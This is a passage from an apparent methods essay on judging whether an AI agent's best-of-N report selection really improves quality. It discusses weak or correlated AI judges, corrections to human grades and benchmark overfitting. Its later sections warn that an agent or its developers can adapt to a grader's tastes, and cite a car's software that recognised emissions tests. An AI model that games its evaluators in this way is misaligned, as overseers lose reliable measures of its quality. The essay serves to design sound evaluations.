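Noise also accumulates when the laboratory tries many versions of the scoring step and keeps the best. If it tests 99 worthless changes with independent errors, the best one will appear to be an improvement of 0.18 on average, according to a formula from Chen and colleagues. The laboratory therefore needs to test the winning version on fresh tasks.

Suppose forwarded reports score 0.30 higher than random ones, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.44. On 100 questions with known answers, the grader overrated forwarded reports by 0.12 more than random ones, with a standard error of 0.10. Subtracting this bias leaves a difference of 0.18. Combining the two uncertainties gives a standard error of 0.12 and a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.42. The laboratory can no longer rule out that choosing has no effect. Adding questions with known answers would narrow the interval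 more than adding ordinary tasks.

The laboratory should compare the rate of serious failures among forwarded and random reports as well as their average quality, because selection can raise both. In the earlier example, one report in a hundred was broken but scored extremely well. Choosing from eight reports raised average quality by about 0.7, but about 31 of 400 forwarded reports would be broken, compared with 4 of 400 random ones.

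### When the independent grader is weak

A grader with no connection to the agent may also be bad at telling good reports from bad ones. The judge that captured only 21% of the possible gain had a within-prompt correlation of just 0.27 with the reference labels. Even a judge that looks good overall may struggle with eight reports from one agent, because they tend to resemble one another. In a pilot with several answers from the same model, reported in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, the judge had an overall correlation of 0.70 but captured just 2.2% of the possible gain. The pilot had only 24 prompts, so the 2.2% figure is imprecise.

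A weak grader does less harm than a weak chooser. A weak chooser forwards the wrong report, while a weak grader only makes the effect look smaller, as long as its errors are unrelated to the choice. Using more tasks can partly offset this. If the grader's correlation with quality within tasks is r, a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations of quality appears as 0.2 × r in the grades.

| Grader's correlation with quality within tasks | Smallest true effect that 400 tasks reliably detect | Tasks needed to detect a true effect of 0.2 |
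|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 400 |
| 0.7 | 0.28 | 800 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 2,500 |
| 0.27 | 0.73 | 5,500 |

With the weakest grader in the table, a result near zero after 400 tasks would be little evidence of whether choosing helps. A stronger grader that shares the agent's errors is more dangerous because it can give a precise result with the wrong sign.

Showing the grader both reports side by side may help. In 7,000 such comparisons, the same judge gave a tie 4% of the time, compared with 60% when it scored each answer separately, and captured 61% of the possible gain instead of 21%. These figures include 500 easy pairs. The advantage disappeared in a test with four answers and a fixed computing budget. The paper also cites evidence that direct comparison can amplify a judge's biases. The laboratory should try both formats on its known-answer questions, randomising the order of the reports.

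The laboratory should also have the same grader score some reports twice. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), a study of AI-judged wargames, found that with one grading method, rerunning the same judge changed nearly as many outcomes as switching to another developer's judge. Without repeated grades, the laboratory could mistake such noise for a real disagreement between graders.

### What human grades cost

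If a specialist needs four hours to check a report, grading the roughly 750 reports in this design takes about 3,000 hours. To save time, an AI judge can grade every report while specialists grade only a sample, which is then used to correct the judge's average. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives the example of a student who compares two versions of a feedback tool using a judge that favours long answers. The student grades 15 answers from each version without knowing which version produced them, and those grades correct the judge's average even if the student never discovers that the judge favours length.

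This removes bias but may save little work. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, show that the share of human grades saved can't exceed the square of the correlation between the judge's grades and the human ones. For pass-or-fail grades, this explains the earlier limit of one half for judges no more accurate than the model they grade. In their experiments, savings above one half were rare and occurred only when the best models judged much weaker ones.

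A selection metric depends on how well the judge's grades correlate with the specialists' within tasks. At a correlation of 0.27, the judge could save at most 7% of the specialists' work. The table shows the metric's standard error if specialists grade both reports on 100 tasks and an AI judge grades those and 300 more. The simple correction adjusts only for the judge's average error, while the weighted one also gives the judge's grades less weight when the correlation is low.

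| Correlation within tasks | Specialists only | Simple correction | Weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

With the weaker judge, the simple correction is worse than ignoring the judge. High agreement with people doesn't guarantee an accurate pass rate either. Dorner and colleagues point out that a judge that agrees with the true pass-or-fail grades 95% of the time can still be wrong about a model's pass rate by 5 points in either direction, which is enough to reverse the order of two models less than 10 points apart.

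The limit of one half assumes that grading is about as hard as doing the task. A program that reruns the agent's code and compares the output with the report may be far more reliable than the agent. The laboratory should therefore automate such checks first and save its specialists for judgments that no program can make.

### Using the metric again and again

Each published result tells developers something about the test. Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation*, model this as a game in which an evaluator draws some tasks each round and a developer gradually learns which kinds of task to expect. Drawing more tasks makes the score more precise but reveals more. In their model, the evaluator's possible loss from the developer's specialising has an upper limit proportional to:

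tasks revealed so far / (tasks revealed so far + all possible tasks)

With 4,000 possible tasks and 400 per round, this fraction is 9% after one round and 50% after ten. With 100 per round, it is only 20% after ten rounds, but the standard error of each result doubles to 0.14. These are worst-case limits, not predictions. Chen and colleagues cite studies of ImageNet and Kaggle, two long-running sources of public tests, which found less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts.

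In this model, keeping tasks secret only delays the problem. The evaluator also has to add the kinds of task that the test neglects, using sources such as reports of failures in real use. In simulations, the loss from specialising kept growing without these updates, but rose and then fell with them. According to Truong and colleagues, the worst arrangement is to publish every task and rarely change the set, as many benchmarks do.

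Their model covers leaked tasks, but developers can also learn a grader's tastes, since every detailed grade shows them what earns marks. The laboratory can limit this by releasing only the average result. It can also have a specialist who has never worked on the metric grade some reports in each round. If the regular graders find a growing selection effect and the newcomers don't, the agent or its developers have probably adapted to the regular graders.

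### Who employs the grader

All of these precautions assume that somebody at the laboratory wants an honest answer. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) argue that AI measurement as a whole is not external to what it measures, because the same competitive pressures shape the systems and their tests. They compare this to Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran. Another example is the Hubble telescope, whose misshapen mirror passed its tests before launch because the testing instruments were wrong and there was no effective independent cross-check.

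Gasser and colleagues overstate their argument in two places. A finished model doesn't learn from a test unless its developers feed the results back into training, yet they write that models adapt during an evaluation. They also call the decay of every metric inevitable, which is hard to reconcile with the limited overfitting on ImageNet and Kaggle. Their practical advice doesn't depend on either claim. They recommend several evaluators with different incentives, regular outside reviews of whether a metric still measures what it should, and an expiry date for any metric that nobody has revalidated.

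In the Gujarat experiment, the same audit firms reported more accurately under the reformed rules, which suggests that graders needn't come from outside the industry to be more honest. A laboratory could adopt similar rules by having someone other than the agent's developers assign graders at random, pay them a fixed fee and recheck some of their work without warning. An outside body would still have to confirm that the laboratory publishes bad results as well as good ones.

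### Which separations to keep

Several of the steps cost almost nothing, so the laboratory has no good reason to skip them. It can write down its definition of quality, store eight reports instead of one, draw the comparison at random and remove the labels without hiring anyone. However small the budget, the agent's own score should never be part of the grade.

If money is short, the laboratory should reduce the number of tasks before it gives up the independent grader. With specialists grading 100 tasks, the standard error is 0.14 and the smallest reliably detectable effect is about 0.4, but the confidence interval shows this uncertainty. If the laboratory instead saved money by using an AI judge whose errors correlate at 0.5 with the agent's, the judge would overstate the effect by 0.36 standard deviations of the grades, assuming quality and each set of errors have equal variances. Grading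 more tasks would not reduce this bias.

The laboratory can run the placebo chooser once at the start and again whenever it changes how it handles reports. Questions with known answers are harder to omit, particularly if the grader is an AI model, because no other step measures shared errors. A laboratory that has neither specialists nor questions with known answers can still publish how often its judge agrees with the agent's choices, but it should describe the result as a measure of agreement rather than quality.
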